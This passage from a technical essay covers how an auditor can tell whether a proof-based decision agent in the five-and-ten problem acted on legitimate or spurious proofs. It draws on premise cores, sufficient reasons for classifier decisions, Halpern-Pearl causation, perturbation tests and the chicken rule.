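If we replace "U() = 0" with Q, the last line no longer follows, because U's code is unrelated to Q. The test therefore distinguishes between two agents that stored the same number and took the same bill. In the original universe, the correct proof that taking the $5 yields 5 also stops working after the replacement, for the same reason.

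The auditor must replace the conclusion only where it appears as the goal. The formula "A() = 5 → U() = 0" also occurs inside the proof of line 1 in the first derivation, because it is one of the sentences the agent searches for. If the auditor changed it there too, the proof would be about a different agent, for which line 1 might not hold. Mei and Douglas's program also changes only the goal.

An agent can also reach a wrong value without using a contradiction. Suppose PA proves U() = 10 because the agent takes the $10. Then "A() = 5 → U() = 10" follows, since its "then" part is true. The proof fails if the auditor replaces the conclusion with Q, because PA has proved U() = 10 and not Q. To catch this case, the auditor has to replace the "if" part instead. "P → U() = 10" has the same proof for any P, so the proof doesn't use the assumption that the agent takes the $5. Beer and colleagues'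 definition covers both replacements because it applies to any part of a formula.

However, replacing the "if" part can raise a false alarm. In a universe that pays 5 whatever the agent does, the natural proof that taking the $5 yields 5 also ignores the action, but it is legitimate. The auditor needs to know whether the proof of U() = 10 relied on the agent's actual choice, and can find out only by tracing the proof's premises.

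### Judging the proof and not the statement

Ammanamanchi and colleagues' vacuity checker tries to refute a statement's hypotheses without examining its proof. This makes sense for a mathematics problem, whose author intended the hypotheses to be possible. It would be useless for auditing an agent that halts and has no oracle, because PA can refute the hypothesis that such an agent took any action it did not take. The checker could therefore flag every claim about those actions, including the correct claim that taking the $5 yields 5.

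The auditor must therefore judge whether the specific proof the agent acted on is vacuous. The correct claim about the $5 has both a natural proof and a vacuous one, and the opaque-conclusion test flags only the vacuous one. But the auditor needs the derivation itself, and an agent with an oracle doesn't leave one.

The result of a test that examines the proof also depends on how the proof is written. The arithmetical proof that taking the $5 yields 0 uses 5 = 10 as an intermediate step. It relies on the fact that the agent doesn't take the $5, just as the direct proof does. But if we replace "U() = 0" with Q, its last step fails, so the test does not flag it. An agent that looks for short proofs would probably find the direct proof first, but a program that supplies proofs to the agent could choose the longer one.

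If a derivation still works after its conclusion is replaced with an arbitrary symbol, then PA refutes its "if" part, and the derivation gives no information about the payoff. If it no longer works, the auditor learns only that the derivation used its conclusion somewhere. Eisenstat's derivation, which assigns 0 to an action worth 10, passes the test because it infers that PA is consistent from the supposition that the payoff is not 0, and it could not do that with an arbitrary symbol. The test does not check the derivation's backward step, from the action to the success of the proof search that would have caused it.

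## Tracing which premises a decision depended on

The opaque-conclusion test misses both Eisenstat's derivation and the arithmetical proof that taking the $5 yields 0. Both reach a wrong payoff by relying on the agent's own code. An auditor can look for this fault by working out which premises a claim needs.

### Minimal sets of premises

Many automated solvers can already report a set of premises that is enough to derive a conclusion. To prove that the conclusion follows from the premises it is given, such a solver adds the conclusion's negation to them and shows that the resulting set is unsatisfiable, meaning its members cannot all be true together. It can then return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the premises that contradicts the negation and therefore implies the conclusion. A core is minimal if the conclusion no longer follows when any one of its premises is removed.

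Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016), in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, extend this idea to proofs that a system never enters a bad state. They describe a system by a list of equations and call a subset of the equations an inductive validity core if it is enough to prove the property. In one of their examples, the system keeps a running total. At each step, it applies some function f to an input and the previous total, then adds the absolute value of the result to the total. Proving that the total never becomes negative requires the absolute value and the addition but not f. A dependency analysis that only follows which variable feeds into which would keep f, because the size of the total depends on it.

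The same conclusion can have several minimal cores. For example, suppose two variables, a and b, both start out true. One equation keeps a true at every step, and another keeps b true. The property to prove is that at least one of the variables is always true.

- With only the equation for a, the property holds whatever happens to b.
- With only the equation for b, it holds whatever happens to a.
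- With neither equation, both variables could become false.

Each equation is therefore a minimal core by itself, and neither is necessary.

The simplest way to find a minimal core is to remove one premise and try the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the premise stays out; otherwise it goes back in. The same test is then repeated for each remaining premise. The result depends on the order of removal as well as on the system. In the example, removing the equation for a first leaves the equation for b, and vice versa.

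This method has to repeat the proof for every premise, and it may never finish, because in many settings no procedure can decide whether a property holds. Ghassabani and colleagues prove that checking whether a core is minimal is as hard as the original verification problem. They also give a faster algorithm that starts from the proof the verifier found but does not guarantee a minimal core. In their experiments, its cores were about 21% larger than minimal ones on average and 725% larger in the worst case.

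### Deleting the agent's definition

To apply this to a proof-based agent, the auditor can treat the definitions of A and U as two separate premises and keep arithmetic as background. In the systems that Ghassabani and colleagues study, one can throw away the equation for any variable outside the core and let the variable take any value, and the property still holds. The auditor does the same with the output of A:

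1. Replace every call to A in U with a symbol x, whose value nobody has specified.
2. Discard the code of A, including any copy of U's source that A reads.
3. Check whether each payoff claim the agent stored still follows, with x in place of A().

In the five-and-ten universe, "x = 5 → U() = 5" follows from the code of U. Proving "x = 5 → U() = 0" requires the agent's definition, because x = 5 and U() = 5 are consistent with all the other premises. The stored 0 therefore depends on that definition.

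The first four rows of the table are for an agent that takes the $10 and provably rejects the $5. The last row is for Eisenstat's agent and universe.

| Claim | Minimal sets of definitions | Does it survive deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the $5 yields 5 | {U} and {A} | Yes |
| Taking the $10 yields 10 | {U} | Yes |
| Taking the $5 yields 0 | {A} | No |
| Taking the $5 yields 10 | {A} | No |
| Action 1 yields 0 | {A, U} | No |

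Deletion catches all the wrong values here, including the two kinds of proof that the opaque-conclusion test misses. It also avoids the false alarm that came from replacing the "if" part of a conditional, because in a universe that pays 5 whatever the agent does, the claim that taking the $5 yields 5 still follows from U.

In Eisenstat's universe, deletion removes the wrong value but doesn't supply the right one, because the code of U gives 10 for action 1 only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. If the auditor adds PA's consistency as a premise, the correct value of 10 follows.

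The auditor must use the same symbol for every call to A. In the version of Newcomb's problem in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the claim that taking one box yields 1,000,000 still follows if x stands for both the prediction and the choice. If the auditor uses x for the prediction and y for the choice, the claim no longer follows, because the agent could take one box (y = 1) when the prediction is two boxes (x = 2) and get 0. Deletion, like any criterion that requires independence from the agent's code, therefore rejects legitimate reasons when the auditor overlooks a copy of the agent.

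The auditor could replace the agent's full definition with a weaker premise, such as "A and B return the same action" in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin. The claims that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1 still hold, since this premise does not specify which action the twins take. But the auditor has to establish the premise by comparing the two programs. If they proved it by running both and seeing that each cooperates, the agent's actual choice would again be one of the premises.

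Deletion requires only the code and the stored claims, so an auditor can use it on an agent that relies on an oracle and leaves no derivation to inspect. However, the check can be inconclusive, because a solver that finds no derivation after the deletion may have missed one. In the five-and-ten universe, the auditor can show that none exists by giving values for x and U() that make the claim false, but this may be hard in a universe that is difficult to predict.

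In the first row of the table, the claim that taking the $5 yields 5 survives because the code of U can support it, but the agent may have derived the claim from its own rejection of the $5.

### Sufficient and complete reasons

A similar problem arises when a program makes decisions about people and must not use certain information. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) studies classifiers that answer yes or no from yes-or-no features. It defines a sufficient reason for a decision as a minimal set of a person's characteristics that fixes the decision, whatever the person's other characteristics. The complete reason is the condition that at least one of the sufficient reasons holds.

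One of their classifiers decides college admissions. It admits applicants who have a good grade average (G) and also meet at least one of three other conditions: they passed the entrance exam (E), they are male (M), or they come from a rich hometown (R):

(G and E) or (G and M) or (G and R)

Sex and hometown are protected features, which the classifier should not use. Suppose that the college's real standard is good grades and a pass in the exam. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam, is not male and comes from a rich hometown. The classifier admits her, which is correct by that standard. To find the sufficient reasons, one checks which of her characteristics would be enough:

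- G and E are enough, because the classifier admits anyone with good grades who passed the exam. Neither is enough alone.
- G and R are also enough, and neither is enough alone.
- G and M would be enough for a man, but M is not one of Lisa's characteristics.

Her admission therefore has one acceptable sufficient reason, {G, E}, and one unacceptable one, {G, R}. The complete reason is "G, and either E or R".

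Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could reverse it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. Lisa's decision is unbiased, because {G, E} contains none. Bob, a man with good grades from a rich hometown who failed the exam, has the sufficient reasons {G, M} and {G, R}. His admission is biased because the classifier would reject him if both his sex and his hometown were different, although changing only one of them would not reverse the decision.

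They also prove that a classifier is biased, meaning that it makes at least one biased decision, exactly when some decision has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature. So {G, R}, a sufficient reason for Lisa's unbiased decision, is enough to show that the classifier is biased. The classifier admits Heather and rejects Nancy. Both have good grades and failed the exam, and neither is male, but only Heather comes from a rich hometown.

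For a proof-based agent, the definition of A corresponds to the protected feature. A payoff claim fails the deletion test exactly when every minimal set of premises that proves it contains that definition. The claim that taking the $5 yields 0 fails, as in Bob's case, while the claim that it yields 5 passes, as in Lisa's.

An auditor who misses a sufficient reason can reach the wrong verdict. Darwiche and Hirth consider a classifier that returns yes when "X and Z" or "Y and not Z" holds. When X, Y and Z are all true, {X, Z} is a sufficient reason. So is {X, Y}, since one of the two conditions then holds whatever Z is. Some earlier algorithms could miss {X, Y} because it is redundant for describing the classifier. If Z were a protected feature, an auditor using such an algorithm would wrongly call the decision biased. The number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially with the number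 of features. But for classifiers in a suitable circuit form, Darwiche and Hirth compute the complete reason in time proportional to the size of the circuit, which lets them test a decision for bias without listing the sufficient reasons.

The reasons also depend on what the auditor treats as background. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) shows that ignoring known links between features can make the reasons longer than necessary. For example, if everyone who passed the exam had good grades, E alone would be a sufficient reason to admit Lisa. The choice of background matters even more for a proof-based agent. If the auditor included the agent's definition, the background alone would imply A() ≠ 5, and therefore every claim about what happens if the agent takes the $5.

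### The reason the agent used

A set of sufficient reasons describes a classifier's inputs and outputs, which can be the same for different programs. Suppose one admissions program checks an applicant's grades, then the exam, and admits at once if both are good. It looks at sex and hometown only if the applicant failed the exam. Another checks grades and hometown first, and looks at the exam and sex only if the applicant does not come from a rich hometown. Both compute the formula above, so they have the same sufficient reasons and the same complete reason for every applicant. But the first admits Lisa because of her exam and the second because of her hometown.

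The theory of sufficient reasons cannot distinguish between these programs, which matters to someone who wants to know why Lisa got in. Someone who only wants to know whether she would have got in from a poorer town doesn't need the distinction, since the answer is yes for both.

A premise core has the same limitation, because it shows what could support a claim, and a claim may have several proofs. Consider the claim that taking the $5 yields 5. An auditor who first tries deleting the definition of the agent, A, gets the core {U} and may conclude that the agent read the universe program. One who first tries deleting U's definition gets {A} and may conclude that the agent relied on a vacuous proof. Neither core is evidence about what the agent did. A core can show propositional justification but not doxastic justification.

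Ghassabani and colleagues measured how much cores vary by running 13 combinations of solvers and proof methods on each of 476 verification problems. They compared cores by Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. The average distance was 0.026, so different tools usually returned nearly the same core, but on at least one problem two cores were 0.878 apart. Stable cores are therefore common in engineering models, but a proof-based agent's construction guarantees rival proofs whenever PA proves that the agent rejects an action.

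An auditor can use a log of the search to determine which proof the agent used. The auditor finds the entry that caused the agent to store a payoff, traces each line back to the lines it was derived from, and lists the premises where the paths end. If the log contains two proofs of the same claim, an agent that stores the first payoff it proves and ignores later proofs acted on the earlier one, even if the later one is better. An agent that collects every proof before choosing may have had both, in which case no single proof was the reason for its choice.

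The auditor should list these premises before trying to shorten the proof. The fast algorithm of Ghassabani and colleagues starts with the verifier's proof, then looks for a simpler form of the argument and discards unneeded intermediate results. The core it returns may belong to a proof that the verifier never produced. Simplifying an agent's log in this way could turn a derivation that used A() ≠ 5 into one that used only the code of U.

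The opposite error is also possible, because a derivation can mention a premise without needing it. An agent might prove A() ≠ 5, prove from the code of U that taking the $5 yields 5, join the two results in a conjunction, and then extract the second. Tracing the derivation back from there would list the agent's definition among the premises. The auditor can remove such detours by deleting lines from the logged derivation and checking that the remaining lines still follow from one another, without letting the solver add new ones.

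### Checking choices against recorded beliefs

Some agents store their reasons in a form that a verifier can read. A belief-desire-intention agent is a program with explicit lists of its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has committed to. It can choose a plan only when its current beliefs and goals meet that plan's conditions. *Practical verification of decision-making in agent-based autonomous systems* (2016) describes how Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues verify such programs. They separate the part of a system that makes decisions from the part that controls its physical movement. A model checker then runs the decision-making program itself on every combination of incoming information that the model allows. It can check statements such as "whenever the agent intends to land, it believes that the runway is clear".

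The model checker covers all runs of the program, while a log records only one. It examines the same beliefs and goals that the program uses to select plans, so nobody has to reconstruct them from behaviour.

The check compares the agent's choice with its beliefs but doesn't test whether those beliefs are true or well founded. This makes sense for a robot, whose sensors can mislead it even when its reasoning is sound. For a proof-based agent, however, the audit is about whether the beliefs are well founded. Suppose a belief-desire-intention agent had the same stored payoffs as the oracle-using agents from the five-and-ten universe, and the verifier checked that it always takes the action it believes to be best. An agent that stores 0 for the $5 bill and 10 for the $10 bill would pass, and so would one that stores 5 and 0 and wrongly takes the $5 bill.

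A stricter specification could require every belief about a payoff to carry a record of the premises behind it, and forbid the agent to act on any belief whose premises include the agent's own definition. The verifier could check this rule mechanically, but the rule would have the same trouble with twins and predictors as the deletion test.

### Whether there is always a reason to find

All these methods assume that the agent had a reason for its decision, but a single correct decision may be luck. A program that picks a bill by some meaningless rule takes the $10 about half the time. But luck is an implausible explanation for a long record of success.

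The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed the general principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, we would expect someone to be able to explain why. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about circuits. The center, a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, formulated the conjecture in 2023.

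The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are built from gates that never send two different inputs to the same output. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has the property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is an algorithm V, running in polynomial time, that takes a circuit C and a string of advice π and satisfies two conditions:

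- For every C that has property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V accepts.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no π for which V accepts.

P would be an outrageous coincidence in a random circuit. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is about

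(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of a hit, so one would expect about a thousand hits, and the probability of none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴. Yet some circuits have property P. A circuit that flips every bit has P because of its structure, which turns n final zeros into n final ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with P has some structure that a short piece of advice can point out.

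The advice can be weaker than a proof, because V may accept some circuits that lack P. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest without any visible pattern has about a 1/e chance of having P, and V must accept it in case it does. If the 99% were 100%, V could make no such mistakes, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This equality means, roughly, that whenever a problem's solutions are easy to check, there is also a short, checkable proof when no solution exists. Most complexity theorists and the Alignment Research Center think it is false.

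In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, its author says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. The Alignment Research Center had earlier proved a similar statement about graphs with surprisingly many triangles, but considered that case too simple to be informative. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an additional assumption, the 99% could be raised arbitrarily close to the highest possible value, though V would be slower. Its author suspects that the conjecture is false, but points out that a disproof should be hard to find, because it would establish NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP. A proof may be no easier to find, since the center expects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nothing could rule out that some circuit has property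 P by chance.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) study very wide neural networks with random weights. They show that such a network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs, as a random function would, exactly when the function each neuron applies is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. They propose using these networks in the conjecture in place of random circuits, with a new rare property, which is that no input in a given set produces an output whose values are all negative. They leave open whether the conjecture holds. If it does, they regard that as evidence that rare behaviour comes with structure that people can detect. If it fails, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and one should expect to find them inside AI models.

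Even if the conjecture is true, an auditor would still need a way to find the advice. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the center's executive director thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than a 50% chance that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it.

The explanation also might not be a legitimate reason, since a network can succeed by relying on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer. The Alignment Research Center hopes eventually to detect when a model performs well on a particular input for the wrong reasons, a project it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. According to the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has yet formulated this goal as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the project is mostly on hold while the center works on explaining why models perform well at all.

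## Changing the problem and watching the decision

In a perturbation test, an auditor changes one feature of a problem, runs the agent again, and compares the new decision with what a good reason would require. A large enough change to a relevant feature, such as a bill's payoff, should alter the decision, while a change to an irrelevant one, such as the number that labels each bill, should not. The test uses only the agent's choices, so it works without a log of derivations, even for an agent with a provability oracle, which leaves no derivation to read.

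### Raising the $5 bill to 20

Suppose the universe program now pays 20 for taking the $5 bill and still pays 10 for taking the $10 bill. An agent that took the $10 bill because 10 is more than 5 should now take the $5 bill.

By Benson-Tilsen's theorem, an agent takes the worse action only if that action's true payoff and first-tried value both exceed the better action's first-tried value, with ties broken in favor of the $10 bill. Benson-Tilsen does not discuss perturbation. The results below come from applying the theorem to changed payoffs.

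The agent that tries 0 first for both bills originally takes the $10 bill after storing a spurious 0 for the $5 bill. After the change, it still takes the $10 bill and gets 10, although the $5 bill would have paid 20. The $10 bill's payoff of 10 beats the 0 tried first for the $5 bill, and if the agent uses the 0 tried first for the $10 bill instead, the $10 bill wins the tie. The unchanged decision shows that the agent's derivation never uses the $5 bill's payoff.

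An agent that tries 100 first for both bills, which is more than either can pay, behaves differently. The $10 bill's payoff of 10 is less than 100, so the agent switches to the $5 bill and gets 20.

The table covers this agent and the seven search orders from the earlier table that lead to the $10 in the original universe. Each column shows whether the agent takes the better bill after one change. In the last column, the bills swap numbers, so ties go to the $5, but each bill keeps its payoff and first-tried value.

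| First-tried values ($5, $10) | $5 bill pays 20 | $10 bill pays 3 | Numbers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 0, 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 0, 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 5, 5 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 5, 10 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 10, 5 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 10, 10 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 100, 100 | Right | Right | Right |

Raising the $5 bill to 20 catches exactly the six agents for which PA proves, in the original universe, that they reject the $5. Two of them, (5, 5) and (5, 10), had stored the true value of that bill, but the test shows they would have stored 5 even if the bill had paid 20.

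Lowering the $10 bill's payoff to 3 also makes the $5 bill the better choice, but it catches only the agents that first try 0 as the value of the $5 bill. If the payoff is lowered to −1, every agent in the table chooses correctly because −1 is not higher than any of the values they try first, so a larger change can be a weaker test.

Swapping the numbers gives the most misleading result. The (10, 5) agent fails, although it is the only one of the original seven that had no vacuous proof about the $5 bill. The (0, 5) and (0, 10) agents pass, although both had stored a false 0. The (10, 5) agent also fails if the $5 bill pays 7. The $10 bill is still better, but the agent first tries 5 as its value, and 7 and 10 are both higher than that, so the agent takes the $5 bill.

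A failure shows that the agent can go wrong in some universe, but not that its original decision rested on a bad reason. Benson-Tilsen considers someone who must set the search order knowing only the actions and the possible payoffs. The only order that guarantees the best choice starts, for every action, with a payoff at least as high as the highest possible one. Any other fixed order fails for some payoffs, so a wide enough set of perturbations would make the (10, 5) agent fail as well as the (0, 0) agent.

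### New universes, new proofs

An auditor cannot change a payoff without also changing how an agent that reads the source code of its universe reasons. The new payoff changes what PA can prove about the universe and the agent.

Changing the problem can create a spurious proof. When the $5 bill pays 7, PA proves that the (10, 5) agent rejects the $10. PA is sound, so it could not have proved this in the original universe, where the agent takes the $10. The change therefore introduced a fault that the original decision did not have. Changing the problem can also remove a spurious proof. PA originally proves that the (0, 0) agent rejects the $5, but when the $10 bill pays −1, the agent takes the $5, so no such proof exists.

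Rewriting the universe program can affect an agent that searches for short proofs even if the payoffs stay the same. In Slepnev's example, a longer calculation in one branch made the spurious proof shorter than the natural one. An auditor who rewrites the program to test such an agent therefore has to keep the new version about as easy to reason about as the old one, but there is no general measure of how easy a program is to reason about.

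The auditor can avoid this by leaving the universe alone and overwriting a value inside the agent after its search has finished. If the auditor replaces the (0, 0) agent's stored 0 for the $5 bill with 20, the agent takes the $5. With the true value, 5, it takes the $10 as before. This shows how the agent uses the number, but not whether it derived the number legitimately.

The two kinds of test match a distinction David Lewis drew between counterfactuals. As *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it, one can change the initial conditions and keep the causal laws, or allow a "small miracle" that breaks a law. Rewriting a payoff changes the conditions in which the agent runs, while overwriting a stored value breaks the rule by which the agent stores values.

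### Recomputing or freezing the search order

Suppose a program sets its own search order. It finds each bill's true payoff by running the universe with a program that always takes that bill, then subtracts 100 from it and tries the result first. In the original universe, it tries −95 first for the $5 bill and −90 first for the $10 bill.

The program takes the $10, because −95 is not greater than −90. It also stores a spurious −95 for the $5 bill, for the same reason that the (0, 0) agent stores 0. It stores either −90 or 10 for the $10 bill, and both are greater than −95, so Löb's theorem again yields a proof that the program does not take the $5.

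When the auditor raises the payoff for the $5 bill to 20, the result depends on whether the program recomputes the order in which it tries values. If it does, it tries −80 first for the $5 bill and −90 first for the $10 bill. It takes the $5 bill, gets 20, and stores −90 for the $10 bill. Subtracting 100 from every payoff doesn't change their ranking, so whatever the payoffs are, a program that recomputes the order makes the best choice and stores a value for the rejected bill that is 100 too low.

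If the auditor instead freezes the order at −95 and −90, the program fails. It takes the $10 bill because that bill's payoff of 10 and the first value tried for it, −90, are both greater than −95. It would take the $10 bill no matter how much the $5 bill paid.

Benson-Tilsen's result about the only safe order does not rule out the program that recomputes, because the result covers only orders chosen without knowing the true payoffs. The program's value of −95 for taking the $5 is false as a statement of what taking the bill would yield, though one could argue that the program still compares the bills, since its first-tried values rank them correctly. The perturbation test cannot settle whether the program should pass, because the auditor has to decide beforehand whether the search order is part of the agent or may change with the problem.

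The same decision arises in judging discrimination. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) imagine that a loan applicant's gender affects the lender's decision through the applicant's salary and through how reliable the lender believes the applicant to be. Someone who thinks only the effect through salary is legitimate can isolate it by supposing a different gender while holding the perceived reliability at its actual value. In the program that subtracts 100, a bill's payoff affects the choice through the proofs about the universe and through the search order. Freezing the order isolates the effect through the proofs, and the $5 bill's payoff has no such effect.

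### When one reason hides another

An agent can also have two reasons, each sufficient for its decision. Suppose an agent spends an hour looking for natural proofs about both bills and acts on them if it finds them. Otherwise it uses a spurious proof that also favours the $10. It finds the natural proofs in time and takes the $10. The auditor then makes the universe so hard to predict that the agent can no longer find the natural proofs, but it still takes the $10. The auditor might wrongly conclude that the natural proofs played no part in the original decision.

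The auditor's reasoning follows the but-for test used in law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Philosophers have a standard counterexample, called preemption, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was also perfect, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy had not thrown. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, even though it clearly caused the bottle to shatter.

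The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl have proposed an influential definition of the cause of a particular event. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version with three conditions for A to be a cause of B:

- A and B both happened.
- There are some other variables, possibly none, such that B would not have happened if A had been different while those variables kept their actual values.
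- No part of A meets the second condition by itself.

Halpern applies this to the bottle by giving each rock a variable for whether it hits. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's does not hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. Billy's rock did not hit, so we may hold that fixed. If Suzy then does not throw, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. The same argument fails for Billy, because Suzy's rock hits and shatters the bottle whether or not he throws.

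The agent with the fallback has the same structure. It did not use its fallback, so the auditor holds that fact fixed and removes the natural proofs. The agent then has no reason to choose the $10, so the natural proofs were a cause of the decision. The spurious proof was not a cause, because removing it while the natural proofs remain changes nothing.

Halpern lets us hold variables fixed only at their *actual* values because more permissive versions gave wrong answers. In one example, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots and kills a prisoner. The original definition counted A's loading the gun as a cause of the death because it let us suppose that B had fired and C had not.

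Sometimes both reasons operate at once. Halpern's example is a forest fire that starts when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have been enough. Removing only one doesn't prevent the fire, and there is no other variable to hold fixed. Under Halpern's definition, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is part of it. The same can happen with an agent that collects every proof before choosing. The auditor would then have to remove both the natural and the spurious proofs to change its decision.

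To hold variables fixed, an auditor has to know their actual values. *Causes and Explanations*, an earlier paper on the Halpern-Pearl definition, points out that a model of preemption needs a variable whose value depends on which event was the actual cause, because otherwise nobody can tell from the model which it was. In the rock example, that variable is whether Billy's rock hit. For the agent with the fallback, it is whether the fallback ran. An auditor can read that in a log but can't infer it from the bill the agent took. For an agent with an oracle, no such variable exists when a claim has both a natural and a vacuous proof.

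The choice of variables can also bias the result. Halpern adds a variable to the forest fire example for whether the match burned without any lightning, and says that the fire starts if lightning strikes or if this variable is true. The variable was false. If we hold it at false and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning becomes a cause by itself and the match is no longer even part of one. Halpern considers this a strength, because the variables in a model express what its user cares about. But it is a reason for auditors to be cautious, because a log that records when the agent relied on spurious proofs alone, but has no matching entry for natural proofs, would bias the result towards the natural proofs in the same way.

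Even a correct causal verdict does not establish whether a reason was good. A fact about an option nobody takes can be a cause of the choice. *Causal Kripke Models* (Ding, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2023), which extends the Halpern-Pearl definitions to possibilities and knowledge, gives an example from chess. A player can move only the knight or the king, and every king move would put the king in check. A bishop covers one of the squares the king could move to, and this seems to be part of why the player has to move the knight. Similarly, the (0, 0) agent's stored 0 for the $5 bill is a cause of its taking the $10, since it would have taken the $5 if it had stored 20. By the same argument, a stored 5 would also have been a cause. The definition tests whether *some* other value would have changed the decision, but the auditor also wants to know whether the true value would have changed it.

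### What choices can reveal about reasons

Economists and philosophers have studied how far one can infer reasons from choices alone. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, describe an agent that sees each option as a bundle of properties, only some of which matter to it. A shopper may care whether a yoghurt is low in fat but not whether its label has an even number of letters. An explanation of the shopper's choices specifies which properties matter in each situation and how the shopper ranks bundles of those properties.

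Whether choices reveal that a property matters depends on how the options differ. In a working paper, *Reason-Based Rationalization* (2013), Dietrich and List consider someone who picks the larger of two T-shirts, which is also the blue one. The choice could be about size or colour. Attributing it to size requires options that differ in size and, as far as the available choices allow, in nothing else. For choices that are varied enough, Dietrich and List give exact conditions under which the reasons inferred this way account for all of them.

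The five-and-ten problem starts with the same ambiguity as the T-shirts. The $10 bill has both the higher payoff and the higher number, so a program that always takes the higher-numbered bill makes the same choice as one that takes the bill with the higher payoff. Raising the payoff of the $5 bill to 20 gives that bill the higher payoff but leaves it with the lower number, so only the program that chooses by payoff switches to it.

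Some features never vary independently. Dietrich and List imagine a voter who chooses an experienced candidate in one election and a young one in another, where every candidate is either experienced or young but never both. The voter may have made the first choice because they like experience or because they dislike youth, and no vote between such candidates could show which.

Even a complete record of an agent's choices can fit several explanations. One of Dietrich and List's characters, Chocoholic Coco, picks a fruit at random from a basket unless it contains a chocolate-covered one, when he picks one of the largest fruits. Perhaps the smell of chocolate makes him start to care about size. Or perhaps he always cares about both size and the presence of chocolate, but ranks fruit by size only when chocolate is present. He would choose in the same way from every basket under either explanation.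 Dietrich and List prove that any explanation in which an agent's concerns change between situations has an equivalent in which they stay the same, provided those concerns may include features of the situation itself.

The same is true of some proof-based agents. Suppose that no bill pays 100 or more, and compare the agent that tries 100 first for every bill with the program that subtracts 100 from each payoff and recomputes its search order. Both take the better bill in every universe the theorem covers, so no change to the payoffs can tell them apart. However, the first agent stores the true payoff of the bill it rejects, while the other program always stores a false one. The first agent's value is true because PA cannot prove that the agent rejects a bill. If PA did prove this, the agent would store 100 for that bill and then take some bill for which it had stored 100. That is impossible,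 because the stored value for the bill it takes is always true and no bill pays 100.

Whether such a difference matters depends on what one wants to explain. In *What Matters and How it Matters* (2017), Dietrich and List apply their model to moral theories that permit the same actions for different reasons. They compare this to W. V. Quine's point that different scientific theories can fit the same observations. In their view, anyone who cares why an action is right should not treat these moral theories as equivalent.

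Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher, objects in *Dietrich and List on reasons* that their model covers only one kind of reason, which is what an agent ultimately cares about, such as staying dry. Rain is another kind of reason. It gives someone who wants to stay dry a reason to carry an umbrella because of what it implies about the results of carrying one, not because the person values rain. An audit of a proof-based agent concerns this second kind, because the auditor already knows that the agent wants money and needs to find out how it reached its beliefs about the bills. Dietrich and List's results therefore apply to these agents only by analogy, with the features used in a derivation taking the place of the properties an agent values.

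When several explanations fit all of a person's choices, Dietrich and List suggest using other evidence, such as what the person says or how their brain responds to particular properties. They also suggest preferring the simpler explanation, although simplicity can mean few relevant properties or stable ones, and the two may conflict. The stored payoffs are enough to distinguish the two programs that always agree. In the original universe, one program has stored 5 for the $5 bill and the other −95.

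## Agents designed to avoid spurious proofs, and where the design fails

A designer can build an agent that has no spurious proofs to find, instead of auditing each decision. The best-known way is the chicken rule, which makes an agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take. If PA proved that such an agent rejects the $5, the agent would take the $5, and PA would have proved something false. Because PA is sound, no such proof exists, and PA cannot use one to derive vacuous claims about what taking the $5 would yield.

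Vladimir Nesov worked out the rule in April 2011 as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". It is named after the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each threatens to crash unless the other swerves. The agent similarly threatens to take any action that it proves it won't take, which would make the proof's conclusion false.

### The two lemmas

The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* has a provability oracle and follows three steps:

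1. For each action a, ask whether PA proves A() ≠ a. If it does, take a at once.
2. For each action a, find a utility u such that PA proves A() = a → U() = u. If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

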